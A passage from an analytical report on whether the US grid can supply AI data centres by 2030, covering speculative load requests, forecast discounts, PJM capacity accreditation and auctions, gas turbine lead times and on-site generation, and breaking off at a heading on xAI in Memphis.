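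These plants would also count for less than 49 GW of accredited capacity, because most are solar, wind and batteries. St. John reports just under 5 GW of gas plants with agreements and about as much in batteries, which together would count for 6 to 7 GW. If the remaining 40 GW or so were all solar, it would add less than 3 GW more, though any wind would count for more than solar. PJM expects data centres to add up to about 30 GW of demand between 2025 and 2030.

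PJM's studies treat a plant with a signed agreement as if it were running. Until an abandoned project is formally withdrawn, later applicants may therefore have to pay for upgrades to a grid that is less crowded than the model assumes.

### From request to energised data centre

There is no national queue or count of large loads. A developer usually applies to the local utility, which studies whether its lines and substations can carry the load. Dominion, the main utility in Virginia, then takes customers through three contracts. The first authorises engineering work, the second authorises construction and commits the customer to repay the cost if it pulls out, and the third is an agreement to take electricity, with a minimum payment. Dominion has about 70 GW of requests pending. Requests at the first stage are much weaker evidence of future demand than those at the third, but headline totals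 usually add them together.

Grid works follow the contracts. In crowded areas such as Northern Virginia, where waits run up to seven years, these works determine how soon a site gets power. An energised site doesn't draw its full load on the first day, because operators install servers in stages.

PJM has no load queue. Each autumn, utilities tell it how much to add to its demand forecast for big new customers. PJM Inside Lines' *PJM Kicks Off Annual Process of Vetting Large Load Requests* (2026) describes the process, whose rules PJM tightened this year. Utilities must report the contract status of each project and ask customers whether they have applied for the same load elsewhere. Demand in the next few years needs a firm commitment, such as a service agreement, but the requirement is looser for later demand. PJM has also hired a consultancy, Charles River Associates, to judge how much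 data centre demand is likely to appear, and will publish the resulting forecast in January 2027.

Asking customers about duplicate requests would improve the forecasts, but a developer has little reason to disclose that it would build only at whichever of four sites gets power first, and it may not yet know whether it wants just one.

### What happens when applicants have to pay

Requesting power used to cost next to nothing, and a developer who secures a place in the queue can sell the site to a cloud company at a premium. Cloud companies apply in several places because they don't know which utility will be quickest, and several developers may apply separately in the hope of winning the same tenant. So the same planned data centre can appear on the lists of three or four utilities.

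Ohio provides the clearest test of how much of the requested load is serious. AEP Ohio, which serves the Columbus area, stopped signing up new data centres there in 2023 because it was running out of transmission capacity. Requests eventually passed 30 GW. In July 2025 the state's regulator approved new terms for data centres above 25 MW. They must pay for at least 85% of the electricity they sign up for, whether they use it or not, for up to 12 years. They must also show that they can afford it, and they owe a fee if they leave. AEP Ohio then reported that its requests had fallen to 13 GW.

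More than half of the requests disappeared once they carried a cost. Some may have been real projects that developers took to another state or decided to supply with their own power. The companies behind the remaining 13 GW were willing to commit to a decade of payments, so they probably do want the electricity, and 13 GW is a huge amount for one utility.

A charge deters speculative requests only if it is large enough. Texas passed a law in 2025 that requires large loads to pay at least $100,000 for a study and to disclose duplicate requests. That fee is too small to deter anyone with even a half-serious plan for a data centre costing billions. ERCOT's list stood at 63 GW at the end of 2024 and had more than tripled by November 2025, although regulators were still writing the detailed rules. In Virginia, Dominion's largest new customers must sign 14-year contracts with minimum payments from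 January 2027. A sharp fall in Dominion's 70 GW list after that would suggest that much of it was speculative.

### How utility forecasts have compared with outcomes

Utilities have long tended to overestimate growth in demand. In 1974 they forecast that US peak demand would keep rising by about 7% a year, as it had for decades. It grew by less than 3% a year over the next ten years, and customers paid for many plants that nobody needed. Berkeley Lab researchers later compared the plans that a dozen western utilities made in the mid-2000s with what happened by 2014, and found that most had overestimated growth in both energy use and peak demand. Later plans were not much better, because forecasters were slow to accept that growth had slowed.

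That same slowness produced the opposite error when growth returned. Grid Strategies, a consultancy that adds up the forecasts planners file with federal regulators, found that in 2022 planners expected US peak demand to rise by 23 GW over five years. By 2025 their five-year forecast was 166 GW. The two forecasts can't both have been good, and no one can check the second until 2030.

So the history doesn't support a fixed rule such as "cut every utility forecast by half". The older forecasts went wrong mostly because planners extended a trend in the whole economy's demand. Today's forecasts depend on the uncertain plans of a few very large customers, so the errors could be larger in either direction.

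ERCOT has tried to correct for this using its own data. Data centres already on its grid drew about half as much power as they had requested, so it cut new data centre requests to 49.8% of their stated size. It also cut projects backed by a utility officer's letter rather than a signed contract to about 55%, and assumed that all projects would start six months late. These changes lowered its forecast of peak demand in 2031 from 218 GW to 145 GW. Even the lower figure would require the Texas grid to serve a peak about 70% above its record within six years. The adjustments are sensible, but they are based on how earlier data centres behaved, and most of those were smaller and not built for AI.

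### Checking the total against the supply of chips

Duplicates are hard to find one by one, but adding all the forecasts together can reveal them. If the data centres in those forecasts would need more chips than the world will produce, at least some of the forecasts are wrong.

London Economics, a consultancy, checked US load forecasts against global chip supply in 2025 for the Southern Environmental Law Center, which opposes many new gas plants. US planners expected data centres to add about 57 GW of demand between 2025 and 2030. London Economics calculated that this would require more than 90% of the world's new chips, though the US buys less than half of them. It concluded that the forecasts were much too high.

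The reasoning is sound, but the estimate now looks too low. It implies that the world could add only about 63 GW in that period. The world's stock of AI computing tripled in 2025, so roughly half of the 30 GW that Epoch AI counted at the end of that year must have come online during the year, even allowing for more efficient new chips. Six years of additions at that constant pace would total about 90 GW.

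The outcome depends almost entirely on how fast chip production grows. Suppose that the world added 15 GW of AI capacity in 2025 and that half of each later year's addition goes to the US:

| Yearly growth in additions | World additions, 2026–2030 | US half |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75 GW | 38 GW |
| 30% | 176 GW | 88 GW |
| 80%, the recent trend | 604 GW | 302 GW |

Grid Strategies found that utilities' forecasts in 2025 implied about 90 GW of data centre growth by 2030, compared with about 65 GW expected by market analysts. A forecast of 90 GW looks too high if chip output stays flat, about right at 30% growth, and far too low if the recent trend continues. People therefore can't use chip output to settle a disagreement about vetted forecasts unless they first agree on how fast it will grow.

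It is much better at exposing raw lists of requests. Around 70% of the Texas requests were for data centres, which is roughly 160 GW. Dominion's 70 GW brings the total for just two systems to 230 GW. That is more than the world would add in five years at 30% growth. Halving it, because data centres draw less than they request, still leaves 115 GW, which exceeds the entire US share before counting Ohio, Georgia, Arizona or anywhere else. (Not every data centre runs AI, so the comparison is a little harsh.)

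### What federal rules change

States have traditionally decided how big customers connect to the grid, while the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) regulates long-distance transmission and wholesale markets. In October 2025 the energy secretary, Chris Wright, asked FERC to consider national rules for large loads. Nearly 200 organisations commented, according to RMI.

FERC decided against a single rule for now. On 18 June 2026 it issued separate orders to six regional grid operators. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) describes these as "show-cause" proceedings, in which each operator must justify its existing terms for large loads or propose better ones. American Action Forum's *FERC Data Center Orders Accelerate Grid Connection* estimates that a normal rule would have taken two to five years, whereas the orders came with deadlines of 30 and 60 days.

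The operators filed their main proposals on 16 November. PJM wants to study power plants and large loads together and to finish in one year instead of two (PJM Inside Lines, *PJM Plan Would Cut Interconnection Process Time in Half*, 2026). Applicants would have to put up money earlier. *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC* (Howland, 2026) reports that other operators concentrated on flexible loads, clearer costs and rules for customers who bring their own capacity. FERC has not yet ruled on these plans, so most data centres still follow whatever process their state and utility require.

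The rules for co-located loads are further along. FERC (2026) defines these as loads connected on a power plant's side of its link to the grid. In December 2025 the commission ordered PJM to offer such customers three new kinds of transmission service, which let a data centre pay for less grid power than its full demand, or take interruptible power while it waits for upgrades. In June the commission accepted some of PJM's terms and sent others back (Troutman Energy Report, *FERC Addresses Arguments on Rehearing and Requires Additional PJM Tariff Revisions*, 2026).

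PJM had planned to cut off large loads during shortages if no new generation matched them. FERC rejected most of this plan in October, finding that it intruded on states' authority and appeared discriminatory (Howland, 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan*). That leaves open who loses power first if PJM connects data centres faster than power plants.

The orders leave the longest list of load requests largely unaffected because it is in Texas, and most of the state is outside FERC's control over transmission. They also don't reach much of the Southeast and West, which has no regional grid operator. Even where the orders apply, faster studies don't add generating or transmission capacity. If PJM's plan goes ahead, the first visible effect may be shorter lists, as the earlier payments drive out weak applicants, and a commentator could easily mistake that for falling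 demand.

### Discounting 100 GW of requests

Suppose that a group of utilities reports 100 GW of data centre requests for 2030. Turning this into a forecast of demand takes three discounts:

expected demand = requests × share that are unique × share that gets built × share in use by 2030

In the low estimate, 40% of requests are unique, close to the 43% that survived in Ohio. Developers build 55% of those, and the finished sites draw 50% of their requested load by 2030, both close to ERCOT's figures. In the high estimate, utilities have already vetted the list, so 80% of requests are unique, developers build 80% of those, and the sites draw 75% of their requested load.

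| | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Requests | 100 GW | 100 GW |
| After removing duplicates | 40 GW | 80 GW |
| After cancellations | 22 GW | 64 GW |
| In use by 2030 | 11 GW | 48 GW |

The low estimate may discount some projects twice, because Ohio's payments drove out speculative requests as well as duplicates. The high estimate assumes unusually reliable customers. Still, McKinsey's ratios of requests to expected demand give almost the same results. The ratios are nine for all US projects and two for the firmest, which would reduce 100 GW of requests to 11 GW and 50 GW. Such a close match is luck, and the ratios depend on McKinsey's own demand forecast, but the match suggests that the discounts are not wildly wrong.

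Applying the same discounts to the 230 GW of data centre requests in Texas and at Dominion gives between 25 and 110 GW. The low end would be a quarter of the lower test case, while the high end would exceed it even though the requests cover only two systems. A list of requests can therefore support almost any forecast for 2030 until someone sorts it by contract stage.

### When a long queue is evidence of scarcity

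A queue is good evidence of scarcity when the applicants are ready and have something to lose. A data centre is short of power if it has chips on order, a finished building and a signed service agreement but still has to wait two years for a substation. The applicants who stayed in Ohio are also short of power if AEP can't serve them. Longer waits for the projects that do get connected are another bad sign, and those waits have grown for power plants since 2000.

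The length of a connection queue is poor evidence on its own that electricity supply will cap AI scaling, particularly where applying is cheap and most applicants withdraw. Long waits can also make the queue longer, because developers respond by applying earlier and in more places, which slows the studies for everyone.

High prices would normally help to distinguish a real shortage from a long queue of connection requests. St. John reports that the total cost of PJM's capacity auctions, which pay plants to be available at peak times, rose more than eightfold over several years to a record $16.4 billion. But PJM uses its own demand forecast to decide how much capacity to buy, and that forecast includes data centres that don't exist yet. If some of them are never built, customers will have paid for a shortage that was partly a forecasting error.

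The plant queue needs a different reading, because permission to connect is what's scarce there. A developer's six-year wait in PJM's studies shows that new supply is slow to get onto the grid. The 49 GW that already has agreements is held up by something else, so shortening the queue would do little for it. The 2,061 GW total doesn't prove that power is coming, since some projects withdraw, or that it can't come, since some of those plants weren't ready to build.

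## Estimating how fast power plants can be built

Plants that have recently started running are a better guide to how fast supply can grow than connection queues, which show what developers would like to build. The EIA counts newly operating plants every month.

### What the US has been adding

In 2025, developers added 53 GW of large power plants and batteries to the US grid, the most since 2002, according to EIA's *New U.S. electric generating capacity expected to reach a record high* (2026). The 2024 breakdown also draws on EIA data, as reported in Energi Media's *Solar, battery storage to lead new U.S. generating capacity additions in 2025* and Utility Dive. In *So Much Solar*, Gearino (2026) went through the list of every plant that started up in the first half of 2026.

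| Nameplate GW | 2024 | 2025 | 2026, planned | First half of 2026, built |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solar | 30.8 | 27.2 | 43.4 | 11.5 |
| Batteries | 10.3 | 15 | 24 | 8.2 |
| Wind | 5.1 | About 5 | 11.8 | – |
| Gas and everything else | 2.4 | About 6 | 6.8 | 2.7 (fossil only) |
| Total | 48.6 | 53 | 86 | – |

The planned figures are what developers report to the EIA at the start of the year, and they overestimate what will be built. Developers planned 62.8 GW for 2024, as Free Press Journal reported, and built 77% of it. In 2025 they built 84% of a planned 63 GW. The 2026 plan of 86 GW looks even less realistic. Developers finished slightly less solar in the first half of 2026 than in the first half of 2025. To meet the plan, they would need to finish 32 GW of solar in the second half, about twice what they managed a year earlier. A total of 55 to 70 GW for the year is more likely.

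Even so, the United States is building at close to its fastest pace, at least by nameplate capacity. The record is the 58 GW added in 2002, according to EIA's *U.S. developers report half of new electric generating capacity will come from solar* (2025), but 57 GW of that ran on natural gas. CSIS puts the whole 2001 to 2005 boom at over 220 GW.

China's National Energy Administration reported about 430 GW of new capacity in 2024, nearly nine times the American total. Roughly 277 GW of it was solar and 80 GW was wind, so nameplate figures exaggerate China's progress too. But China also added more than 50 GW of coal and gas plants. US gas capacity grew by only about 1 GW that year, according to an early EIA estimate in ESG Review.

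### How accreditation works

PJM calculates its accreditation ratings with a measure called marginal effective load carrying capability, or ELCC, which federal regulators approved in early 2024. PJM simulates its grid hour by hour under many combinations of weather and breakdowns, and looks for the hours when supply might run short. It then works out how much a little more of each resource would help:

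accredited share = reduction in expected shortage from 1 extra MW of the resource ÷ reduction from 1 extra MW that never fails

The rating is marginal, meaning it applies to the next megawatt added to the existing grid, so it can fall even if the technology doesn't change.

Solar loses value quickly as more is built, because all the panels in a region produce at roughly the same time. The first few gigawatts help on hot afternoons, when air conditioners are running. Once there are enough panels to cover the afternoon, the risk of a shortage moves to the evening, when another gigawatt of panels does almost nothing to help. CSIS used a PJM rating of 13% for solar in early 2025, and PJM's rating for 2029/30 is only 7%, even for panels that follow the sun. Ontiveros and colleagues report that planners in some congested parts of Texas now give new solar no credit.

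As more batteries are built, each one does less to prevent shortages, because the shortages that remain are longer and batteries run out. Suppose a grid's worst shortages last four hours. A 1 GW battery that stores four hours of electricity can supply its full 1 GW throughout. Once developers have built enough batteries to cover those shortages, the remaining shortages might last eight hours. The same battery holds 4 GWh, so it can supply only 0.5 GW throughout, and its rating falls to about 50%. A battery with two hours of storage would get 25%. Batteries that store more hours of electricity delay this decline but don't prevent it.

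PJM rates gas plants below nuclear plants because a single winter storm can disable many gas plants at once, by freezing pipelines and causing equipment to fail across a whole region.

Suppose now that developers in PJM build 10 GW of each:

| | Nameplate | PJM's 2029/30 rating | Accredited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combined-cycle gas | 10 GW | 75% | 7.5 GW |
| Four-hour batteries | 10 GW | 57% | 5.7 GW |
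| Solar that tracks the sun | 10 GW | 7% | 0.7 GW |
| Total | 30 GW | | 13.9 GW |

The 30 GW of new capacity could reliably serve about 14 GW of data centres. If the battery rating then fell to 30%, the next 10 GW of batteries would add only 3 GW. (The solar panels aren't useless. They would generate something like 22 TWh a year and save a lot of gas, but accreditation only asks about the worst hours.)

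Discounting a new plant to its accredited value and then taking off another 20% for PJM's reserve margin counts much of the same risk twice. The reserve margin is the amount by which installed capacity, before any discount for breakdowns or darkness, should exceed peak demand. Accredited capacity already includes that discount. A data centre that draws a steady 1 GW adds exactly as much risk as 1 GW of perfectly reliable capacity removes, so it needs 1 GW of accredited capacity.

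By these ratings, the US added less than half as much firm capacity in 2025 as in 2002, even though it nearly matched that year's record for nameplate capacity. The gas plants added in 2002 would count as 34 to 43 GW at PJM's current ratings, depending on how many were combined-cycle. The 53 GW that developers added in 2025 would count as only about 16 GW, if wind gets the 34% that CSIS used.

More than half of that 16 GW is batteries, and counting them at 57% is probably too generous. Ontiveros and colleagues argue that on most grids another four-hour battery now adds little. PJM's rating contradicts this for its own grid, where batteries are still scarce. But Texas, California and Arizona, which already have many batteries, account for about 80% of those planned for 2026. If batteries were counted at 25%, the 2025 additions would be worth less than 12 GW.

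### Gas plants, from order to operation

Gas is the obvious way to add a lot of firm capacity, and the US once added 57 GW of it in a year. Today the first delay is getting a turbine. Three companies, GE Vernova, Siemens Energy and Mitsubishi Heavy Industries, make about 85% of the world's large gas turbines, and all three are expanding. Epoch AI reports that GE Vernova plans to build 20 GW a year by 2026 and 24 GW by 2028. Siemens Energy could make 17 GW a year in 2024 and plans to make 22 GW a year from 2025 to 2027 and over 30 GW by 2028. Mitsubishi plans to double its output in two years, but Epoch AI found no gigawatt figure for it.

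Epoch AI adds up the turbine production plans of GE Vernova and Siemens until 2030 and gets more than 200 GW worldwide. Nobody publishes the American share of future deliveries, but US customers provide around 40% of GE Vernova's revenue and 20% of Siemens's. The table below applies those percentages to turbines built up to the end of 2029, since a turbine that leaves the factory in 2030 is unlikely to be running that year. It assumes 22 GW for GE Vernova in 2027 and no growth after 2028.

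| | Output, 2026–2029 | US share | Turbines for the US |
|---|---|---|---|
| GE Vernova | 90 GW | 40% | 36 GW |
| Siemens Energy | 104 GW | 20% | 21 GW |
| Both | 194 GW | | 57 GW |

Mitsubishi and smaller manufacturers would add to the 57 GW. American buyers could also outbid other buyers, because power is a small part of the cost of an AI data centre. But some of these turbines will go to data centre sites instead of the grid.

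Developers wait three to four years for a gas turbine after ordering it, up from about 18 months in the past, according to Ontiveros and colleagues. The wait has grown just as long for generator step-up transformers, which raise a plant's output to the voltage of the transmission lines. A developer can order both at once and get permits, a pipeline connection and financing while waiting. Construction can then take as little as a year, according to CSIS, though a combined-cycle plant takes longer because it also needs a boiler and a steam turbine to use the waste heat.

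Altogether, a gas plant used to take about two years to develop and now takes at least four. Combined-cycle plants take four to six years in some regions. A company that orders its equipment in December 2026 would therefore be lucky to have a plant running by the end of 2030. (Smaller turbines derived from jet engines can run within 18 to 24 months of an order, Epoch AI notes, but they can cost over 50% more.)

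This makes gas power supply in 2030 easier to forecast than most things about AI, because nearly all the large plants that will be running by then must already be planned. Early in 2025, CSIS found nearly 30 GW of gas due by 2030 in the EIA's data and more than 70 GW in a wider survey by S&P. *An Inflection Point for the U.S. Power Sector* (Taylor and Reolfi, 2026), a study for the Environmental Defense Fund, found 51.6 GW of planned fossil capacity at the start of 2025. Developers cancelled only 1.5 GW of it that year and have announced more since.

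Very little of the planned gas capacity will come online soon. Developers planned 6.3 GW of new gas for 2026, and Ontiveros and colleagues expect less than 10 GW in 2027, partly because satellite images show too few plants in advanced construction. The EIA projects that fossil and nuclear capacity combined will shrink by nearly 5 GW by May 2027, according to the law firm Foley.

The turbine shortage is only one cause of delays to gas plants. Since 2020, developers in PJM have abandoned about 24 GW of projects with signed connection agreements, including 13.5 GW of gas. Ontiveros and colleagues cite an analysis in which permits caused 29% of schedule changes for projects in PJM and supply chains caused 23%. They also see more turbines being offered for resale, which suggests that the turbine shortage may ease before the other problems do.

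Transformer shortages can also delay a customer's connection to the grid, and building more power plants wouldn't shorten that delay. For example, a utility might offer a data centre 500 MW in 2027 and later postpone it to 2029 because the transformers and high-voltage breakers for the connection aren't available.

### Old coal, old reactors and hot rocks

Keeping an old plant open adds as much to supply as building a new one with the same accredited capacity, because planners have to replace a plant that closes before they can offer new capacity to anyone else. CSIS expected slower coal retirements to free new plants for data centres, and this has happened. In January 2025 the EIA expected 11 GW of coal capacity to retire that year, but Taylor and Reolfi found that less than 1 GW did, the least since 2009. At the 84% rating that CSIS used for coal, the difference is more than 8 GW of accredited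 capacity, about half of what all the new plants of 2025 provided.

Electrek (2026) reports a larger fall in coal capacity for the same year, 4.4 GW. Part of the difference may come from plants that switched from coal to gas, which would reduce coal capacity without any plant closing. By either figure, retirements were far below the forecast. The delay can't last indefinitely, because 70% of the coal fleet is at least 40 years old.

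Nuclear power will add little by 2030. CSIS listed three closed reactors that could restart: Palisades in Michigan (800 MW), due in October 2025, Three Mile Island Unit 1 in Pennsylvania (835 MW), due in 2028, and Duane Arnold in Iowa (600 MW), which had no firm date. Palisades evidently missed its date, because US nuclear capacity grew by only 60 MW in all of 2025, according to Electrek. CSIS cites a Nuclear Energy Institute estimate that upgrades to working reactors could add 3 GW or more. It doesn't expect new designs to contribute much until the mid-2030s.

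Geothermal developers, who drill for heat deep underground, promise hundreds of megawatts by 2028. Epoch AI thinks 40 GW is plausible by 2035, which is too late for either test case.

### How tight the grid already is

PJM buys accredited capacity for future years in auctions, so its results show whether supply is keeping up with expected demand. In the auction for 2026/27, new plants and upgrades provided nearly 2.7 GW, while the forecast of peak demand rose by more than 5.4 GW. The next auction, in December 2025, covered 2027/28 and came up 6.5 GW short of what PJM considers reliable. That had never happened since the auctions began in 2007. The reserve margin was 14.4%, against a target of 20%. (PJM's *2027/2028 Base Residual Auction Report* (2025) first gave slightly different figures, a shortfall of 6.6 GW and a margin of 14.8%.)

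In July 2026, PJM's capacity auction for 2028/29 fell short of its reliability requirement again, this time by 6.8 GW (PJM, 2026). Supply grew by 3.4 GW between the two auctions, to 149.2 GW, but PJM raised its requirement from 152.4 to 156 GW, as Octus reports, so the gap widened slightly. Around 2 GW of the capacity came from coal plants that are converting to gas, according to New Project Media's *PJM auction hits price cap, clears 6.8 GW short of reliability requirement*, and most of that isn't really new.

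The price cap seems to explain only a small part of the shortfall. The 2028/29 auction ended at the cap of $325 per megawatt-day, and without the cap the price would have been about $555. PJM warns that a cap can discourage investment. But in the previous auction, only 0.8 GW of plants offered their capacity at prices above the cap, an eighth of the shortfall, so a higher price would have bought little extra capacity from existing plants. It might have persuaded more companies to build, but most of their plants would have opened after 2028.

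PJM's *2027/2028 Shortfall Paper* (2026) explains that under PJM's rules, a shortfall of more than one percentage point triggers an investigation, and if it persists for two more auctions, PJM must hold an emergency "backstop" auction to buy new capacity. *PJM files backstop auction plan at FERC to meet capacity shortfall* (Howland, 2026) reports that PJM proposed a backstop auction in August 2026, before the rules required one, citing data centre demand that could grow by 70 GW by 2038.

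Regions outside PJM could also run short of capacity. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets reliability standards for the US and Canada, publishes a Long-Term Reliability Assessment each year that looks ten years ahead. Ontiveros and colleagues report that NERC's 2025 edition warned of possible shortfalls in 13 of the 23 areas it studied. They calculate that the spare accredited capacity on US grids, after covering peak demand and reserves, is already close to zero and will turn negative by 2027.

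These warnings all depend on demand forecasts, which have the weaknesses described earlier. The measured growth in supply is harder to dispute. PJM serves roughly a fifth of US peak demand, so an increase of 3.4 GW there would correspond to about 17 GW a year nationwide.

### Did supply stall because demand did?

Ontiveros and colleagues estimate that the US adds barely 15 GW of accredited capacity a year, after retirements, and that this will rise past 20 GW by the end of the decade. Epoch AI argues against this kind of pessimism, saying that the US built little because it needed little. If supply had fallen short of demand, prices would have risen. Real US electricity prices and sales have both barely changed in twenty years, so weak demand must have limited construction.

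This account of the past is mostly right. CSIS, which is much more worried about supply, agrees that electricity use has hardly grown since 2007. A study for the Pennsylvania Public Utility Commission describes the current growth in PJM's region as the first rapid growth in nearly twenty years. China also fits the argument, since its electricity use rose by almost 7% in 2024, giving its companies strong reason to build. The price evidence is a little weaker than it looks, because cheap shale gas lowered fuel costs for much of the period and could have hidden a rise in building costs.

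If the US built power plants slowly because demand was flat, its ability to build faster is untested. Flat demand is also a reason to expect a slow start over the next four years. Rob Gramlich, president of Grid Strategies, told Fortune that after 25 years of little growth utilities "got out of practice on building new infrastructure", as Arshad reports. Factories that made turbines and transformers for a flat market also need time to expand.

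Supply is responding to higher demand and prices, as it should be if Epoch AI is right. Battery additions rose by almost half in 2025, and Energy-Storage.news' *US on track to double BESS capacity by 2028, EIA reports* reports plans for another 54 GW between mid-2026 and the end of 2028. Turbine makers are expanding, and owners are keeping coal plants open. But new gas plants take at least four years, so most of the response to the prices of 2025 and 2026 can't appear before 2029 or 2030.

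The estimate of 15 GW a year also holds up fairly well. Subtracting coal retirements reduces the 16 GW calculated above for 2025 to between 13 and 15 GW, depending on whose retirement figure is right, and PJM's auctions suggest about 17 GW. None of these checks is precise, and two rely on PJM's ratings, but it would be surprising if the true figure were 30 GW.

Ontiveros and colleagues therefore disagree with Epoch AI more about what to count than about what is happening. Both expect much more gas from 2028. Epoch AI reaches a comfortable total partly by counting a fifth of solar's nameplate capacity, or 40 GW out of 200 GW over five years. PJM's latest rating would give 14 GW. Epoch AI also relies heavily on data centres that generate their own power or switch off at peak times, and Ontiveros and colleagues expect a great deal of on-site generation too. Ontiveros and colleagues have the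 better case on the narrower question of firm power from the grid.

### What AI could get from the grid by 2030

A low and a high estimate for the five years from 2026 to 2030 show how much depends on a few assumptions:

| | Low: nameplate and rating | Low: accredited | High: nameplate and rating | High: accredited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas | 40 GW at 75% | 30 GW | 70 GW at 75% | 53 GW |
| Batteries | 75 GW at 25% | 19 GW | 100 GW at 57% | 57 GW |
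| Solar | 120 GW at 7% | 8 GW | 200 GW at 13% | 26 GW |
| Wind | 20 GW at 34% | 7 GW | 40 GW at 34% | 14 GW |
| Nuclear restarts and upgrades | 1.6 GW at 95% | 2 GW | 5 GW at 95% | 5 GW |
| Coal retirements | 25 GW at 84% | −21 GW | 5 GW at 84% | −4 GW |
| Net gain | | About 45 GW | | About 150 GW |

The low estimate for gas is slightly less than the total for fossil projects that were planned at the start of 2025 and weren't completed or cancelled that year. The high estimate is S&P's total. The low estimates for solar and wind are a little below the pace of 2025 because Congress has ended their tax credits early. Projects that didn't start construction by July 2026 must be running by the end of 2027 to qualify for the credits.

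Taylor and Reolfi count about 285 GW of plants planned or under construction in mid-2026, nearly all due by 2031. That is enough to cover the low estimate, which needs about 257 GW of new plants. The high estimate needs about 415 GW, so developers would have to propose and finish well over 100 GW of additional projects. Solar and batteries can be built fast enough to make this possible, but it would be a remarkable achievement. In accredited terms, the high estimate would come close to repeating the gas boom of 2001 to 2005, while the path that Ontiveros and colleagues expect adds up to nearly 90 GW, roughly midway between the low and high estimates.

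Capacity could grow by less than the low estimate. McKinsey expects 50 to 75 GW of old coal and gas plants to retire by 2030, which would cancel much of the gain. Retirements on that scale seem unlikely while capacity prices are this high and the government is ordering some coal plants to stay open.

AI won't get all of the new capacity, because factories, electric vehicles and ordinary data centres need power too. Data centres accounted for a little over half of the growth in peak demand in the planners' forecasts that Grid Strategies added up. AI gets half of the new capacity in the low estimate and three-quarters in the high one. It also keeps the 15 to 22 GW it already had at the end of 2025, most of it supplied by the grid.

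| | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| New accredited capacity for AI, 2026–2030 | 23 GW | 113 GW |
| AI capacity at the end of 2025 | 15 GW | 22 GW |
| Firm grid capacity for AI by the end of 2030 | 38 GW | 135 GW |
| Compared with the 100 GW case | 62 GW short | 35 GW to spare |
| Compared with the 250 GW case | 212 GW short | 115 GW short |

The total would be around 70 GW on the path Ontiveros and colleagues expect, with an AI share between these two. The lower test case would then be about 30 GW short.

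Planners can connect more customers despite a shortage of this kind if they accept thinner reserves, as PJM is already doing. If every US grid fell as far below its reserve target as PJM has, the grids could serve roughly another 30 GW of demand, with a higher risk of blackouts in extreme weather. The national totals also don't show where the capacity is. Texas is getting the largest share of the new solar and batteries, but its grid is only weakly connected to the rest of the country, so a surplus there would do almost nothing to relieve a shortage in Northern Virginia.

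The grid alone could not supply the higher test case of 250 GW. Even with the high estimate, about half of the growth needed would have to come from data centres that bring their own power or agree to go without power when the grid is strained.

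## Counting power that does not wait for the grid

Data centres can get power sooner by building their own power plants, known as on-site or behind-the-meter generation, or by connecting to the grid as flexible loads, which agree to draw less for a few hours when supply is short. The grid alone would leave the lower test case with anywhere from a 62 GW shortfall to a 35 GW surplus, so these two options could determine whether US AI data centres reach 100 GW by 2030.

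According to Ontiveros and colleagues, most developers who build on-site generation plan to rely on it until their grid connection arrives, and a few plan never to connect. Once a site connects, its generators usually become backup, so adding their capacity to that of the new connection would count the same supply twice.

### Ways to generate power on site

Because large gas turbines take years to arrive, data centre developers mostly buy smaller machines.

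| | Time to power | Cost | Manufacturing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small gas turbines, many derived from jet engines (about 30–115 MW each) | Normally 18–24 months; months for rented mobile units | Can be over 50% more to build than combined-cycle plants | New orders mostly arrive after 2030 |
| Gas engines (0.5–20 MW each) | About a year at the fastest large site | Less efficient than large turbines | INNIO: 3.5 GW a year in 2025, about 10 GW by 2030 |
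| Fuel cells | One to two years | Extra equipment to handle sudden changes in load | 3.8 GW of firm orders, nearly all for Bloom Energy |
| Solar with batteries and gas backup | About two years | Little fuel, but a lot of land and storage | US solar factories can make over 55 GW of panels a year |

Most of the figures for gas engines and fuel cells come from Holbrook, Boswall and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026), in *What is So Hard About Behind-The-Meter Power For Datacenters?*, another SemiAnalysis report. They find that developers have shifted from turbines towards engines, a technology utilities rarely want. Caterpillar is nearly tripling its output of large engines from the 2024 level. Some buyers have turned to new suppliers. The developer Crusoe ordered 1.21 GW of turbines for $1.25 billion from Boom Supersonic, an aircraft company that had never sold a power plant.

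Holbrook and colleagues estimate that a whole off-grid plant costs about $5 billion per gigawatt of computing equipment. Spread over 15 years of constant running, that adds about $38 to each megawatt-hour the equipment uses, before fuel, maintenance and interest. If the grid connection arrives after three years and the plant then sits idle, it adds about $190. Using a plant only until the grid connection arrives is therefore expensive unless the owner can sell or move the plant's equipment afterwards.

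Connecting to the grid used to be far cheaper than building an off-grid plant, but Holbrook and colleagues argue that cheap connections no longer exist at gigawatt scale, since somebody has to fund new plants either way. That narrows the cost gap, although Newsroom America's *Data center developers plan more than 100 off-grid gas plants* (2026), a summary of MIT Technology Review's reporting, still describes building a plant as generally more expensive.

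Developers accept the cost because waiting for the grid would lose them so much revenue. Michael Thomas estimates in *Bypassing the Grid*, a study by his research firm Cleanview, that an AI data centre brings in $10 billion to $12 billion per gigawatt each year, so the plant costs about half a year's revenue. Holbrook and colleagues put the cost at 20 days' revenue, but they assume an AI company that sells its models' output for $100 billion per gigawatt a year. Thomas's figure is the better guide for developers, who mostly rent out computing capacity.

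Running without the grid is also technically hard. On a large grid, the spinning mass of many generators smooths out sudden changes in demand, and a short circuit draws enough current to trip the breakers. An isolated site needs its own way to do both. Fuel cells, batteries and solar panels supply much less current into a short circuit than engines do. Fuel cells also need supercapacitors to cover sudden jumps in load. Holbrook and colleagues estimate that Project Jupiter, a planned 2.45 GW fuel-cell site in New Mexico for OpenAI and Oracle, would need about 1.6 GW of supercapacitors. The largest existing installation has 58 MW.

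Solar doesn't need a pipeline and avoids most of the air permits. Epoch AI describes a proposal for solar microgrids of 100 MW to 1 GW each, with batteries and some gas backup, and reports an estimate that the US Southwest has room for over 1,000 GW of data centres powered this way. But each site needs a lot of land. Running 1 GW of load on solar alone takes about 4 GW of panels, which would cover twice the area of Manhattan, and enough batteries to last the night.

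The working example of a solar microgrid is a tiny data centre in Nevada, which Crusoe and the battery recycler Redwood Materials have run since June 2025 on 12 MW of solar panels and 63 MWh of used car batteries. With the grid as backup, it had power 99.2% of the time over seven months. As of late 2025, Epoch AI knew of no plans for a gigawatt-scale data centre run mainly on solar, so solar microgrids will probably add little by 2030.

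### xAI in Memphis

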